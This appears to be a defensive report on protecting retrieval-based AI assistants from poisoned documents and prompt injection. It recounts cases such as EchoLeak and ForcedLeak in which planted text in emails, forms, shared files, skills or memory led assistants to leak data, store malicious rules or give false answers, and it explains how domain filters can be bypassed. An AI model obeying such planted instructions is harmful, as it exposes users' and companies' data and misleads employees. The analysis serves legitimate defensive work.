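A false figure can last much longer if somebody copies it. RoyChowdhury and colleagues describe an honest manager who copies one from Copilot's answer into a new report and shares it. Copilot can then retrieve that report for other employees, even after the attacker has deleted the original document. The record of origin correctly lists the manager as the author, so a system that ranks managers' reports highly would rank this one highly too.

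RoyChowdhury and colleagues didn't test whether an outsider could do the same by email. The permissions wouldn't prevent it, because the employee is allowed to read the email, just as the manager is allowed to read the shared report. But the three sentences that succeeded were all instructions, and Chen and colleagues' tests showed that recent models are much better at ignoring such instructions. The plain false report failed only because Copilot also found the genuine one. If the company had no genuine document on the subject, the manager would have had no conflict to notice.

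### What the vendors changed

| Case | Where the text entered | Known fix | Does the fix use origin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI | Public channel | Patch in August 2024 | Unclear |
| ConfusedPilot | Shared file | None reported in the study | No fix to judge |
| EchoLeak | Email | Fix on Microsoft's servers in May 2025, reportedly with limits on outside messages | Partly |
| ForcedLeak | Website form | Approved list of addresses for the agent's output | No |
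| GeminiJack | Email, invitation or shared document | Changes to retrieval and indexing | Unclear |

Salesforce's fix is the best documented. The company recovered the lapsed domain and stopped its agents from sending output to addresses outside an approved list. It described the list as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection", according to The Hacker News (2025). Planted instructions may therefore still work, but the fix blocks the route by which data left. Strangers can still write in the form, and a planted enquiry could lead the agent to give the employee a false answer, because that answer doesn't have to leave the company.

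Microsoft seems to have gone a little further. Reddy and Gujral, who worked only from public material, write that Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. Both measures require the system to identify which content came from outside.

Google's fix is harder to judge. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reported that Google changed how the products retrieve and index documents, and separated Gemini Enterprise from Vertex AI Search, the search product that shared the flaw. Noma wrote that the fix dealt with the underlying confusion between instructions and content. But Noma's head of research told SC Media that Google hadn't disclosed the technical details, so it isn't clear how Noma could be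 sure.

Reddy and Gujral propose a stricter rule, under which an assistant would use internal sources by default, add outside ones only when the user asks for them, and not mix the two without authorisation. They argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if emails from unknown senders never inform answers about internal projects. But in their own chart of defences, they mark the internal-only default as failing to stop data from leaving without the user clicking anything, and they tested neither claim.

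The default against outside content would not have blocked the stranger's enquiry in ForcedLeak, because the employee explicitly asked the agent to read it. The ban on mixing would have been more useful, because the agent didn't need other prospective customers' addresses to answer one enquiry. Excluding all outside text would make the product pointless for a sales team, whose work is largely answering it. For such teams, it is more practical to limit what outside text can cause the assistant to do. Other companies may be able to quarantine outside documents until somebody approves them.

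### What a "trusted" label guarantees

Restrictions like these depend on the system marking some sources as trusted and others as untrusted. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), written partly by staff of Microsoft's Security Response Center, classifies injection attacks along nine dimensions. The first is the source label, which is the trust status that the system's own policy assigns to whatever carries the planted instruction. The operator decides this label, so the same email could be trusted in one company and untrusted in another.

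A trusted label makes an attack harder if the system restricts what untrusted text can do, because an outsider then has to get into a trusted source first, perhaps by taking over an employee's account. But Chang and colleagues stress that the label doesn't mean that the content is harmless or that every instruction in it is authorised. They compare two identical emails containing a planted instruction, one from outside the organisation and one from a dishonest colleague. A system that trusts internal mail would restrict only the first. A signature wouldn't help with the second if the colleague held a valid signing key.

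They also distinguish trusting a source's facts from trusting its instructions, which source rules tend to merge. An employee may reasonably believe the finance department's report on last quarter's sales without wanting a sentence in it to make the assistant send an email. Under their definition, the user's task and the operator's policy still limit any authority a trusted source has. An assistant could apply this by taking facts from a trusted document but not orders. That would have stopped the ConfusedPilot sentences but not a well-written false report.

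Text can also end up with a more trusted label than its source deserves. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on Copilot's long-term memory that used an ordinary-looking document about Albert Einstein. Copilot summarised the document and, as the planted text instructed, asked whether the summary was helpful. When the user answered, Copilot stored a malicious rule that affected later conversations. A stored rule like this may later be retrieved as trusted guidance, even though it came from an untrusted document.

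In the memory attack, as in ForcedLeak and the case of the manager's copied sales figure, text moved from a less trusted place to a more trusted one, and the system or its users judged it by its new location. A source label would remain reliable after such moves only if every copy and summary inherited the lowest trust level of the material that went into it. If a company applied this rule strictly, many of its documents would be labelled untrusted, because a great deal of office writing draws on outside emails.

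In another of their cases, the attacker used a skill, a file of instructions that a user installs to teach an agent a task. The attacker took a legitimate security skill from a collection curated by OpenAI and added instructions in invisible characters. The user installed the altered file in Anthropic's Claude and trusted it. Anyone reviewing the file in the normal way would have seen nothing wrong with it.

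Research on defences has paid little attention to the source label. Chang and colleagues examined nine collections of test attacks, and two of the best known, AgentDojo and IPIArena, don't specify whether the planted text comes from a trusted source. A defence could do well on both without showing that it can handle an attack from inside a trusted source. Chang and colleagues call DualView the first collection to focus on this distinction.

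### How often does this happen?

These five cases show that the attacks were possible in products that large companies used. In four of them, the assistant read text from someone with less access than its user, followed the instructions in it, and produced a link or an image that carried data out. The Hacker News quoted Ravia, who leads the Aim team, calling ForcedLeak a variant of EchoLeak and predicting more such flaws in popular agents, and GeminiJack supports that prediction.

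These five demonstrations don't show how common real attacks are. Researchers carried out all of them, and security companies have little reason to announce which products they failed to break into. Aim Security and Noma also sell protection against such attacks. EchoLeak was a test on a real product, although Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind.

According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers. Slack (2024) said that it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data, and that the attack required "very limited and specific circumstances". Vendors can search their own server records, so these statements are some evidence that customers were not harmed. But victims would rarely have reported anything, because a broken image gives little reason for suspicion, and a false answer with no link to its source gives even less.

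The demonstrations also don't show how well the same attacks would work today. Copilot ran on GPT-4 at the time of EchoLeak, and the vendors have since changed their models and filters. Four of the five cases relied on a specific gap in the handling of links or images, which a vendor can close after learning of it.

Khodayari and colleagues could count planted instructions on the public web because anyone can read it. Outside researchers can't read a company's mailboxes and customer records, so a comparable count would have to come from the companies themselves or their software suppliers. Noma advised Salesforce customers to check their existing enquiries for unusual instructions, and those checks could begin such a count.

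## What do domain allowlists and blocklists stop, and what do they miss?

Salesforce fixed the ForcedLeak vulnerability with a list of addresses its agents could send output to. Operators can also use such a list to control which websites a model reads, either writing it by hand or filling it from published reputation ratings. A program checks each page's address against the list, so the protection depends on which part of the address it checks and when.

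### Which part of the address counts

In the address docs.example.com/guides/leave, the host is docs.example.com and the path is /guides/leave. The owner registered only example.com and can create any number of subdomains under it, such as docs.example.com.

Docker's *Fetch Tool* gives unusually exact rules for matching domains when agents read web pages. An entry for example.com covers that host and all its subdomains, while .example.com covers only the subdomains. Neither covers badexample.com, a separate domain that a stranger could register.

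An allowlist can admit untrusted sites if the software checks addresses incorrectly. According to Sonatype's *CVE 2026 24052*, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to check only whether an address started with a trusted name. An attacker could therefore have passed off modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com, which the owner of example.com controls, as the trusted site modelcontextprotocol.io. Anthropic has since fixed the error.

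Anthropic has also warned about lookalike letters, such as a Cyrillic "а" in amazon.com. An exact comparison treats the imitation as a different domain, so an allowlist should reject it unless an administrator has pasted the wrong version into the list. A blocklist would let it through, as it would any other unlisted domain.

Most filters include subdomains automatically. This is convenient when a company has separate sites for manuals and support, but some hosting services give each customer a subdomain, so an allowlist entry for the service admits every customer's site. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, developers can list a single subdomain, which excludes the parent domain and the other subdomains. The search company Parallel accepts whole endings such as .gov and .edu, but an entry for .edu would admit students' personal pages along with the universities' own.

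### When the program checks

A search engine can apply the list while searching, so that all ten results come from permitted sites, or it can delete forbidden results afterwards, which might leave only two. A program can also check the address again when the model tries to open a page, as Docker's tool does before it contacts the site.

An operator who applies a domain filter to searching but not to fetching can still expose the model to sites the filter would exclude. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* opens only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, but these include addresses from earlier search results and fetched pages. A comment on a permitted page could therefore link to an attacker's site, and the model could follow the link.

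Anthropic's search and fetch tools also treat paths differently. A search filter can include an entry with a path, such as example.com/blog, but in a fetch filter such an entry never matches. A developer who puts one in a fetch allowlist will soon see errors, because it admits no pages. The mistake is much easier to overlook in a fetch blocklist, where the entry blocks nothing.

Some sites have links that forward visitors to any address written into the link. If a tool checks only the first address, an attacker can use a permitted site's forwarding link to deliver a page from a forbidden site. Docker's tool checks the destination of every redirect against the list and rejects forbidden destinations before reading any data from them.

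A model that can run code may not need the fetch tool, because its code can request pages directly. Anthropic's Claude Science product sends this traffic through a local proxy that allows only listed domains.

Even when a program checks every address, domain lists can fail on text that has moved from one site to another. If someone copies a blocked page to a new domain, a blocklist won't stop the copy. Web archives and translation services show other sites' pages under their own addresses, so allowing one admits much of the web. The Teams service in EchoLeak created a similar gap by fetching outside addresses on request.

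Pages can also load comments from another company's server, but the filter checks only the host of the page itself. Anthropic's fetch tool doesn't support pages built by scripts, so it would probably miss such comments. An agent using a full browser would see them.

File-hosting sites are a more common problem. Docker's sample allowlist contains github.com and the subdomains of githubusercontent.com, and anyone with a free GitHub account can publish files on both.

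### What the commercial tools offer

The main commercial filters differ most in how many domains they accept. OpenAI's *Web search* accepts up to 100 allowed or 100 blocked domains, but only through the Responses API, its newer interface for developers. xAI's *Web Search* accepts five of either. Five may be enough to restrict an assistant to a few product manuals, but a five-domain blocklist couldn't cover the eight platforms that Zhang and colleagues blocked in their test on user-generated content.

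Google's standard search tool has a blocklist but no allowlist. Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search* shows how to use the blocklist, which has a default limit of 2,000 domains. Developers need Google's enterprise platform to use it because the Gemini API doesn't support it. Customers on that platform who want an allowlist can switch to an outside search engine, as Google Cloud's *Grounding with Exa web search* explains.

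Google Cloud's Google Search tool, a version for building agents, also accepts 20 "preferred" domains and restricts search results to them. But developers can separately give the tool specific pages to read, and it will fetch those from any domain that isn't on the blocklist, even if it isn't on the preferred list.

Microsoft's *Web search tool* uses a separate product, Bing Custom Search, to restrict agents to chosen domains, paths or single pages. Microsoft 365 Copilot administrators can exclude up to 1,000 domains from web results, according to Topedia's *Domain Exclusion for Web grounding in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). This setting does not cover the mailbox, so it would not have stopped the EchoLeak email.

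AWS's *Web Search in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds domain and published date filtering* (2026) announced in August that each list can hold up to 100 domains. Perplexity's search filter takes 20 entries, according to the software library TanStack.

| Search tool | Allowed domains | Blocked domains | Can it filter by path? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100 | 100 | Not offered |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Search only |
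| xAI | 5 | 5 | Not offered |
| Google Search, enterprise platform | None | 2,000 | Not offered |
| Google, agent-building version | 20 | 2,000 | Not offered |
| AWS | 100 | 100 | Not offered |
| Microsoft, through Bing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Perplexity | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| Parallel | 200 across both lists | 200 across both lists | Yes |

Anthropic, xAI and Perplexity don't allow an allowlist and a blocklist in the same request. Microsoft limits path filters to two subfolders when an entry includes the pages beneath it, which is enough to select one Reddit community but not much more.

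Filters can fail even without an attacker. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer reported that blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests. Other runs gave 5 and 65 cases. Another participant couldn't reproduce the problem, and it didn't recur in the developer's next few runs. It wasn't clear whether the model had read the blocked pages or the tool had only listed them.

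An operator could lose its domain filter by changing search engines, even if it leaves its own list unchanged. LiteLLM, which gives developers one interface to many companies' models, ignores the filter when it uses Microsoft's Bing tool because that tool has no equivalent setting. The operator could check for this by asking a question that usually brings up a blocked site, then inspecting the sources.

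### A list in the prompt is only a request

Before OpenAI offered a domain filter, developers tried to restrict searches through the wording of the prompt. In *Restricting Responses API Web Search to Specific Domains*, a developer put a "site:" search command in the question. This seemed to work but didn't return the source's exact address. Operators can also list trusted domains in the prompt, as one Icelandic test did, and tell the model to use only those.

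A model instructed to use only listed sites may do so most of the time, but nothing prevents it from using others. If the search itself is unrestricted, the model reads any planted text before deciding whether to ignore it. That text may include a false claim to be an official source or an argument for making an exception. A program that checks addresses against the list doesn't read the page, so the page's text can't affect the result.

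A list in the prompt is more flexible, though. An operator can ask the model to use official pages for safety and customers' experiences for comfort, which an ordinary domain filter can't do. The operator could also enforce a broad list in code and use the prompt to state preferences within it.

Enforcement in code also depends on who controls the list. Some tools let the agent set a filter each time it searches, so a planted instruction could tell it to add the attacker's site. AWS prevents this by letting an administrator set a second list that the agent can't change. Fernandes, in *An agent can narrow its own web search, but never widen it*, explains how the two combine. The agent can search the set of sites

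$$R = (A_{\text{admin}} \cap A_{\text{agent}}) \setminus (B_{\text{admin}} \cup B_{\text{agent}})$$

where $A$ is a set of allowed sites and $B$ a set of blocked ones. If the administrator allows sec.gov and reuters.com, and the agent asks for sec.gov and attacker.example, the search covers only sec.gov. Had AWS merged the two allowlists, the agent could have added any site it liked. Anthropic also lets administrators restrict searches for a whole organisation, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool*.

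### Ten results, three rules

Suppose a customer asks why an invented router, the Harbour R2, keeps losing its connection, and an unrestricted search returns ten pages. The operator considers three rules:

- **Blocklist:** block forum.example, a public forum.
- **Host allowlist:** allow only harbour.example, the manufacturer, and regulator.example, the telecoms regulator, with their subdomains.
- **Path allowlist:** allow only harbour.example/support, docs.harbour.example/r2 and regulator.example/faults.

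| Page | Written by | Blocklist | Host allowlist | Path allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harbour.example/support/r2-drops | Staff, with customers' comments below | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| docs.harbour.example/r2/firmware | Staff | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| regulator.example/faults/broadband | Staff | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| harbour.example/community/8841 | Customer | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| files.harbour.example/u/3310/fix.pdf | Customer | Kept | Kept | Removed |
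| regulator.example/consultations/212.pdf | Member of the public | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| news.example/reviews/harbour-r2 | Journalist | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| r2-fixes.example/guide | Unknown site owner | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| harbour-support.example/r2 | Impostor | Kept | Removed | Removed |
| forum.example/t/r2-drops | Member of the public | Removed | Removed | Removed |

The blocklist removes one page, but not the impostor. The host allowlist does remove the impostor, but it also removes the journalist's review, which might have been the only page to mention a design fault. It keeps three pages written entirely by outsiders, so someone could get an advert for a fake repair service through the filter by posting it in the manufacturer's community.

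The path allowlist removes those three pages but keeps the customers' comments under the support article, because they share its address. No address rule can separate the comments from the article, so the system would have to extract only the article, or the manufacturer would have to check comments before publishing them. The operator would also need to keep its paths up to date, since the manufacturer might move its community forum under /support.

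### Failing closed and failing open

An allowlist rejects any site that isn't on it, which engineers call failing closed. An attacker gains nothing by registering a new domain, but useful sites that the operator never thought of are also unavailable. A blocklist fails open, meaning it accepts every unlisted site. The journalist's hot-dog page would have passed almost any blocklist, because nobody had a reason to list that site beforehand. Blocking it afterwards would do little to stop somebody from publishing the same claim elsewhere.

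Blocklists still make sense for large, known sources of unwanted text, such as Reddit. An attacker whose obscure website is blocked can easily set up another, but cannot easily replace Reddit's audience or its high position in search results. Blocking Reddit therefore removes a valuable place to plant text, though it also removes the honest discussions there.

Both kinds of list also go out of date. If a trusted organisation lets its domain lapse, an allowlist still admits whoever buys it, as Salesforce's list did in ForcedLeak. A blocklist can keep excluding a site long after a new owner has cleaned it up.

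Even when an allowlist fails closed, the model may answer from its training data if the permitted sites contain nothing useful. Google Cloud notes that Gemini's answers can lack support from search results when the sources aren't relevant enough. An operator that wants every answer to rest on permitted sources therefore needs a separate rule for when the search finds nothing useful.

### Does an allowlist end poisoning?

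An allowlist stops attackers who can publish only on their own sites, provided that none of those sites is on the list and the program checks addresses correctly. It would block the hot-dog page and the pages with forged credentials that Chen and colleagues tested. It would also stop their most successful attack, in which several planted pages appeared to agree, unless the attacker could get all the pages onto permitted sites.

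An illustration in Fernandes's post contrasts a prompt asking for trusted sources with a gateway where "Trusted sources are all there are". Here "trusted" means only that the administrator has listed the domain, so if the list includes Reddit, anyone who can post there can still get text to the model.

Even a careful allowlist can admit text that the site's owner didn't write. OpenAI's sample for a medical question allows five sites, including the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov. The organisations running the trials write the site's entries, so a drug company's description of its own trial appears under a government address. The sample also blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia, which adds no protection because none of them is on the allowlist.

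A narrow allowlist could help an attacker who can write on a permitted site. If the search engine returns ten results, all from allowlisted domains, the attacker's forum thread might reach the model even if it would have ranked thirtieth on the open web. The model would also receive fewer correct pages that contradict the thread.

A domain filter also cannot identify a page that was written in good faith but is wrong. Fernandes gives the example of a four-year-old page about a tax rule, which may look exactly like a current page. AWS's date filter could exclude that page, but it would also exclude old pages that are still correct.

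Willison (2025), in *10th September 2025*, calls Anthropic's domain allowlist "a much stronger mechanism" than its rule against fetching addresses that the model has made up. He was discussing the theft of private data, where an attacker needs a permitted site that will pass on whatever the model sends it. An attacker who wants to plant a false answer needs a permitted site that accepts their text. An allowlist can therefore protect against theft and still admit poisoned pages. For example, a museum website on the list might keep its server logs private but let visitors post comments.

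## Which write controls keep untrusted documents out?

A company controls the write paths into its own knowledge base, so it can check text before the assistant searches it. It has no such control over outside sources, such as a museum that accepts comments. Suppose an outside benefits adviser emails a new draft of the company's parental leave policy. Someone has to decide whether the adviser may submit documents at all, who reads the draft first, how far the assistant should trust it, and how to remove it if it turns out to be false.

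### Submission and review

*LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from the security non-profit OWASP, tells operators to accept data only from "trusted and verified sources" and to validate every document before adding it. In its example, a job applicant's résumé contains white text on a white background that tells the model to recommend the applicant. A reviewer who opens the file would not see this text, so OWASP recommends text extraction tools that ignore formatting. Whoever approves the document should read the extracted text, because the model will read it too.

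OWASP doesn't explain how to verify a source or how a reviewer should recognise a false statement. NIST, the US standards agency, is adapting its general security controls to AI, but the outline that was open for comment until February 2026 concerns predictive AI, not retrieval.

A quarantine holds a new document outside the index until a person or program releases it. *RAG-H* (Ceraku, 2026) describes a system for security analysts that gives each incoming report a single score based on any signature, the required fields and dates, the source's reputation and whether the text contains instructions to a model. The system rejects reports with low scores, admits those with middling scores but marks them as low-confidence, and admits the rest normally.

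Ceraku's tests don't show how well this gate works. When the corpus contained planted reports, they still made up about 40% of the results for the median question, down from 60% without the defences. The paper credits the gate with keeping planted reports out of the clean corpus, but that corpus had none to begin with.

Automatic screening is weakest against plain falsehoods. *Utility Under Attack* put a four-stage screen in front of an assistant's memory, and the screen blocked none of 360 false statements. In a separate run without planted text, it blocked 109 of about 124,000 genuine records because they contained text that looked like passwords. A reviewer who knows the subject can do better. Someone in the personnel department would probably notice a draft that gives ten weeks of leave instead of twelve, while a technician who approves uploads for the whole company might not.

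### A label the writer cannot raise

Approved documents still deserve different amounts of trust, so the system can give each one a trust label as it enters. *Utility Under Attack* assigns the label by channel, treating whatever the user types as internal and web pages, tool output and text from other agents as untrusted.

A writer may ask for a lower label than their own but never a higher one. If $L_{\text{writer}}$ is the highest level that the writer's account or channel may use, the stored label is

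$$L(d) = \min(L_{\text{declared}}, L_{\text{writer}})$$

Suppose the personnel department has level 3 and outside advisers have level 1. If an adviser uploads a draft and declares it level 3, the system still assigns it level 1, so a dishonest writer can't raise text above their own level. A personnel officer who uploads the same draft can mark it as level 1, which is useful because the officer knows it came from outside and the system may have no record of that. But the rule relies on the officer to do this. If the officer forgets, the system stores an outsider's words as the department's own.

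Someone other than the writer must be able to raise a document's label, or the adviser's draft could never become official policy. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agent memory, requires approval from several people or programs with verified identities. If it requires more approvals than there are dishonest approvers, the dishonest ones can't promote a document by themselves, though honest approvers can still promote a bad one by mistake.

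The system should keep the label in a separate field that writers can't edit. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) tested labels written into the text of messages between agents. When attackers forged a label to make a message appear to come from a trusted agent, the share of attacks that Claude failed to refuse rose from 13% to 52%, even though Claude had instructions to distrust incoming content.

### One chunk, two authors

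The retriever fetches chunks, so a label stored only with the original file is lost once the system splits the file. Each chunk needs its own record of the label and source.

A chunk that contains text from two authors has no single correct label. On the leave page, for example, a 500-character chunk might contain the last lines of the policy and the anonymous colleague's comment below them. If the chunk gets the page's label, the assistant will treat the comment as official policy. If it gets the comment's lower label, the assistant may ignore the end of the policy, and anyone could demote part of an official page by commenting next to it.

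The system can keep different authors' text in separate chunks by splitting a page by author before splitting it by length. Many systems also repeat the end of one chunk at the start of the next, and this overlap must stop where the author changes. Comments, email replies and form fields have clear boundaries, but if six people have edited the same wiki paragraph, the system could give it the lowest trust label among the six, or index only the last version that a reviewer approved.

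### Separate indexes

Labels also let the operator put documents with different levels of trust in separate indexes. If the assistant searches the official index first and looks elsewhere only when it finds nothing relevant, planted passages can't displace the policy, however closely they match the question. The operator needs to set a minimum score for relevance, because a vector search always returns its closest chunks. If the minimum is too low, irrelevant official text would keep the assistant from looking at useful outside documents.

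OWASP also recommends partitioning, but to stop one group of users from reading another group's data. As EchoLeak showed, limits on reading wouldn't separate a stranger's email from the leave policy.

A sample policy in an online book by Nakrani, a practitioner, limits the harm from planted text through read permissions. Only the customer who uploads a file can retrieve it, so a false statement in one customer's upload can't reach anyone else. This would protect other customers from the planted support ticket described earlier, but it would also stop the assistant from using one customer's solution to help another.

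### How untrusted text gets a trusted label

A correct label can disappear when software rewrites the text. In an example from Louck (2026), *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, an agent reads a web page with an instruction to send the customer list to a certain address whenever backups come up. The agent saves a note about this in its own words. Weeks later, the user asks about backups, and the agent finds what looks like its own note and sends the list.

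Louck calls this laundering and describes three forms: the agent summarises untrusted text, a trusted tool returns it, or the attacker plants several items that seem to confirm one another. In one set of tests in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026), small open models turned outside text into what looked like the user's own history in 96–100% of cases. Labels can also be wrong without an attacker. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) cites research in which, in ordinary use, memory systems recorded permissions that nobody had granted.

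Louck proved that defences are unsound under laundering if they decide how far to trust an item from its content, or from a derivation history that depends on that content. If $D(x)$ is the trust that a defence gives item $x$, and $\tau$ is one or more laundering steps, the defence is "malleable" if for some item

$$D(\tau(x)) > D(x)$$

Laundering raises an item's trust without approval from the user or any trusted source. Louck used a program that tries every possible sequence of steps in a small model of an agent's memory. It found that storing untrusted text, paraphrasing it and then acting on it breaks such defences.

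Louck's alternative permanently records the origin of text when it enters, and every summary or tool result inherits the lowest trust level among its inputs. Untrusted text can then determine a detail such as a payment's recipient only if two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves that exact action. The program found no violations in the 3,270 states this design could reach.

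The proofs cover three memory slots and at most two sessions, and extending them to larger systems relies partly on an argument by hand. Louck also assumes that the system labels every item's origin correctly on arrival and that attackers can't forge the labels or control the channel for user approvals. Correct labels are hard to guarantee in a real company. Louck's design treats a tool's output as trusted if the tool is on an approved list and its inputs are trusted. An employee's query to an approved customer database would meet both conditions, even if the database returned a stranger's enquiry, as in ForcedLeak. The operator would have to keep that database off the list or label its fields separately.

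The result also doesn't rule out every use of derivation history. Louck's own design tracks what each item came from, but the system records this at each step instead of inferring it later from the text.

Louck tested the design against four alternatives on eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The table shows how often the agent carried out the attacker's action.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
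|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judging content | 0% | 68% |
| Checking derivation history | 0% | 47% |
| Tracking data within one session | 84% | 68% |
| Louck's origin labels | 0% | 0% |

Louck's choices in implementing the competing defences affect these figures. *PerMIT* points out that the session-tracking defence treated everything in memory as trusted, so its failure doesn't show that all systems of that kind would fail. The evidence against judging content is stronger, because Louck also tried a language model as the judge at a range of settings. At the strictest setting that allowed all legitimate actions, 25.9% of laundered attacks succeeded, and stopping every attack required blocking every legitimate action.

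In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), passing planted text through a trusted tool raised attack success to 100%, and keeping the text's original label brought it back to 0%. But low-trust labels also reduced the influence of correct information from untrusted channels.

Louck's design controls an assistant's actions but not its answers, which is a serious gap for an assistant that only answers questions. In the tests, untrusted text still often biased answers under every defence, including Louck's. An assistant using the design could therefore refuse to let untrusted text change an employee's leave record but still tell the employee the wrong number of weeks of leave.

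### Finding and removing a bad source

Some false documents will get through, so the operator needs a way to undo their effects. A version history lets the operator restore the last good text. If someone changes "twelve weeks" to "ten weeks" on a page, restoring the previous version would bring back the right answer, whereas deleting the page would leave the assistant without one.

In *RAGtrap*, Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026) built a system for removing everything a compromised source has supplied. When a chunk enters, the system stores a signed record of its address, its source, the time and a hash, which is a short code that changes if any character in the chunk changes. Separate indexes list the chunks by hash and by source.

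After a bad answer, an investigator looks up the suspect chunk's hash in one index to find its source. If the source is compromised, the operator uses a second index to list all its chunks, then deletes the text, the vectors and anything cached from them. The system refuses later submissions from that source. The system doesn't detect poisoning, so somebody must notice the bad answer first.

Kapelinski and Kreutz planted three passages in each of 206 documents, then compared deleting whole documents with deleting by source. Deleting whole documents removed 1,290 chunks, 672 of them clean. Deleting by source removed only the 618 planted chunks. The set-up guaranteed this result, because they had assigned all the planted passages to one attacker and everything else to other sources.

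Deleting 100 chunks from a collection of 4.4 million took 43 microseconds with the source index and 208 milliseconds without it. These times exclude the work of updating a real database and its caches, and a fifth of a second would hardly matter in an investigation. Tracing a chunk to its source took 79 microseconds. RAGOrigin, an existing method that uses a language model to identify planted passages from their text, took 64.5 milliseconds per passage. It found nearly all of them and wrongly flagged about 1% of the clean ones. Source records are more useful for finding a source's other passages, including those that nobody has complained about, than for their speed, since RAGOrigin could check 1,000 passages in about a minute.

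The lookup traced 99% of planted passages when investigators had the exact stored text. The rest had identical copies under another source, so the system named neither source. An attacker could cause the same failure by submitting one text from two accounts. The share traced fell to 69% when the researchers altered 30% of the suspect passages, and to 50% when they altered half. Operators can avoid most of this loss by logging which chunks the assistant retrieved for each answer.

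The records take little storage, at 575 megabytes per million chunks, and one processor thread can sign about 18,000 chunks a second. But their usefulness depends on how precisely they name each source. The example record in *RAGtrap* names a whole domain, and revoking reddit.com would delete every honest post along with the planted one. For such sites, the operator would need to record the account that wrote each post. Revocation can also miss copies recorded under another name, such as the honest manager's report with the false sales figure.

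### Reviewers and connectors

Storage costs little compared with reviewers' time. If a company changes 500 documents a day and each takes five minutes to review, the reviews take almost 42 hours a day, more than five full-time employees can do. Review also delays corrections. The assistant keeps giving employees the wrong figure, ten weeks, until someone approves the change back to twelve.

Much of the text may enter the index without review through connectors, which are programs that regularly copy new and changed files from a wiki, shared drive or ticketing system. An administrator approves a connector once, and later edits can then enter unchecked. If the connector uses its own account, the system may also record the connector as the author of every file, which hides the identity of any outsider who edited one.

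Nakrani's sample policy labels text from connectors "untrusted-internal" and quarantines only items that an automatic scan rates as high-risk. Text of unknown origin gets the lowest label and the smallest audience. Because the scan selects what to quarantine, people don't have to read every wiki edit, but a wrong leave figure would still get through. The labels also don't distinguish the current leave policy from an abandoned draft if both come from the wiki.

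A company could instead have people review only the pages that matter most, such as the leave policy, and raise the trust labels on those. The rest of the wiki would keep its lower label and stay searchable. How well this works depends on how the system uses the labels. In *Utility Under Attack*, one ranking setting made correct answers from untrusted channels impossible to retrieve.

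## What does a signature on a document prove?

A trust label is only as reliable as the programs that carry it. If a leave policy passes from a wiki to a shared drive and then into an index, a mistake at any step can give it the wrong label. A digital signature travels with the document, so the last program to receive it can check who approved the text without relying on the others.

### Hashing, signing and verifying

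Signing starts with a hash, the kind of short code that RAGtrap stores for each chunk. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. A good hash function makes it impractical to find a second file with the same hash.

To sign its leave policy, the personnel department first creates two mathematically related keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. Its software then hashes the document $d$ and uses the private key to turn the hash into a signature $s$:

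$$s = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, H(d))$$

The assistant later receives a document $d'$, which may or may not be the one the department signed. Its software hashes $d'$ and runs the check

$$\mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, H(d'), s)$$

The check succeeds only if the document hasn't changed since it was signed and the signature was made with the matching private key. Anyone can be given the public key to run the check, because it can't be used to make signatures.

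The assistant also has to know that the public key belongs to the personnel department. Inside a company, an administrator can keep a list of approved signers and their keys. On the web, a company called a certificate authority issues certificates that confirm who holds each key.

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved these exact bytes. The signer may not have written the text, since a department can sign an outside adviser's draft. The signer may also be dishonest or have stolen the key, and the text may be wrong. If the officer who typed ten weeks instead of twelve signs the page, the signature will be valid. It will become invalid if a colleague then corrects the figure without signing the page again.

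### Why HTTPS is not enough

Most websites already use signatures as part of HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts the connection between a browser and a site. The server uses a certificate to show that it controls the domain, and the encryption stops anyone along the way from changing the page. But HTTPS doesn't show who wrote the text on the page, because a forum's server sends a stranger's comment over the same connection as the moderators' rules.

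HTTPS protects a page only until it arrives. If a company saves a copy, a program that reads the copy next year can't use HTTPS to check where it came from, but it could still check a signature on the document itself. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) proposes a defence for government assistants that treats an HTTPS check as the lowest level of evidence and caps the trust score of a document with only that check at 0.5.

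### Signed text on the web

The best-known standard for signing published media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose steering committee includes Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A C2PA manifest is a block of signed metadata attached to a file. It contains a hash of the file and "assertions", which are statements about, for example, what software made the file or whether AI was involved. To check the file, a program verifies the signature on the manifest, hashes the file again and compares the two hashes.

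The manifest usually sits inside the file, and it can't contain a hash of itself. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026) therefore lets the signer choose ranges of bytes to leave out of the hash. An attacker can change anything in those ranges without invalidating the signature.

C2PA began with images but now also covers text. *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists three methods. A web page can hold the manifest in its code or link to it. Structured text, such as a program's source code, can hold it in a comment block. Plain text has nowhere to put metadata, so C2PA writes the manifest in invisible characters called "variation selectors", which normally choose between different forms of a character. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, has 256 of them, so each can stand for one possible value of a byte.

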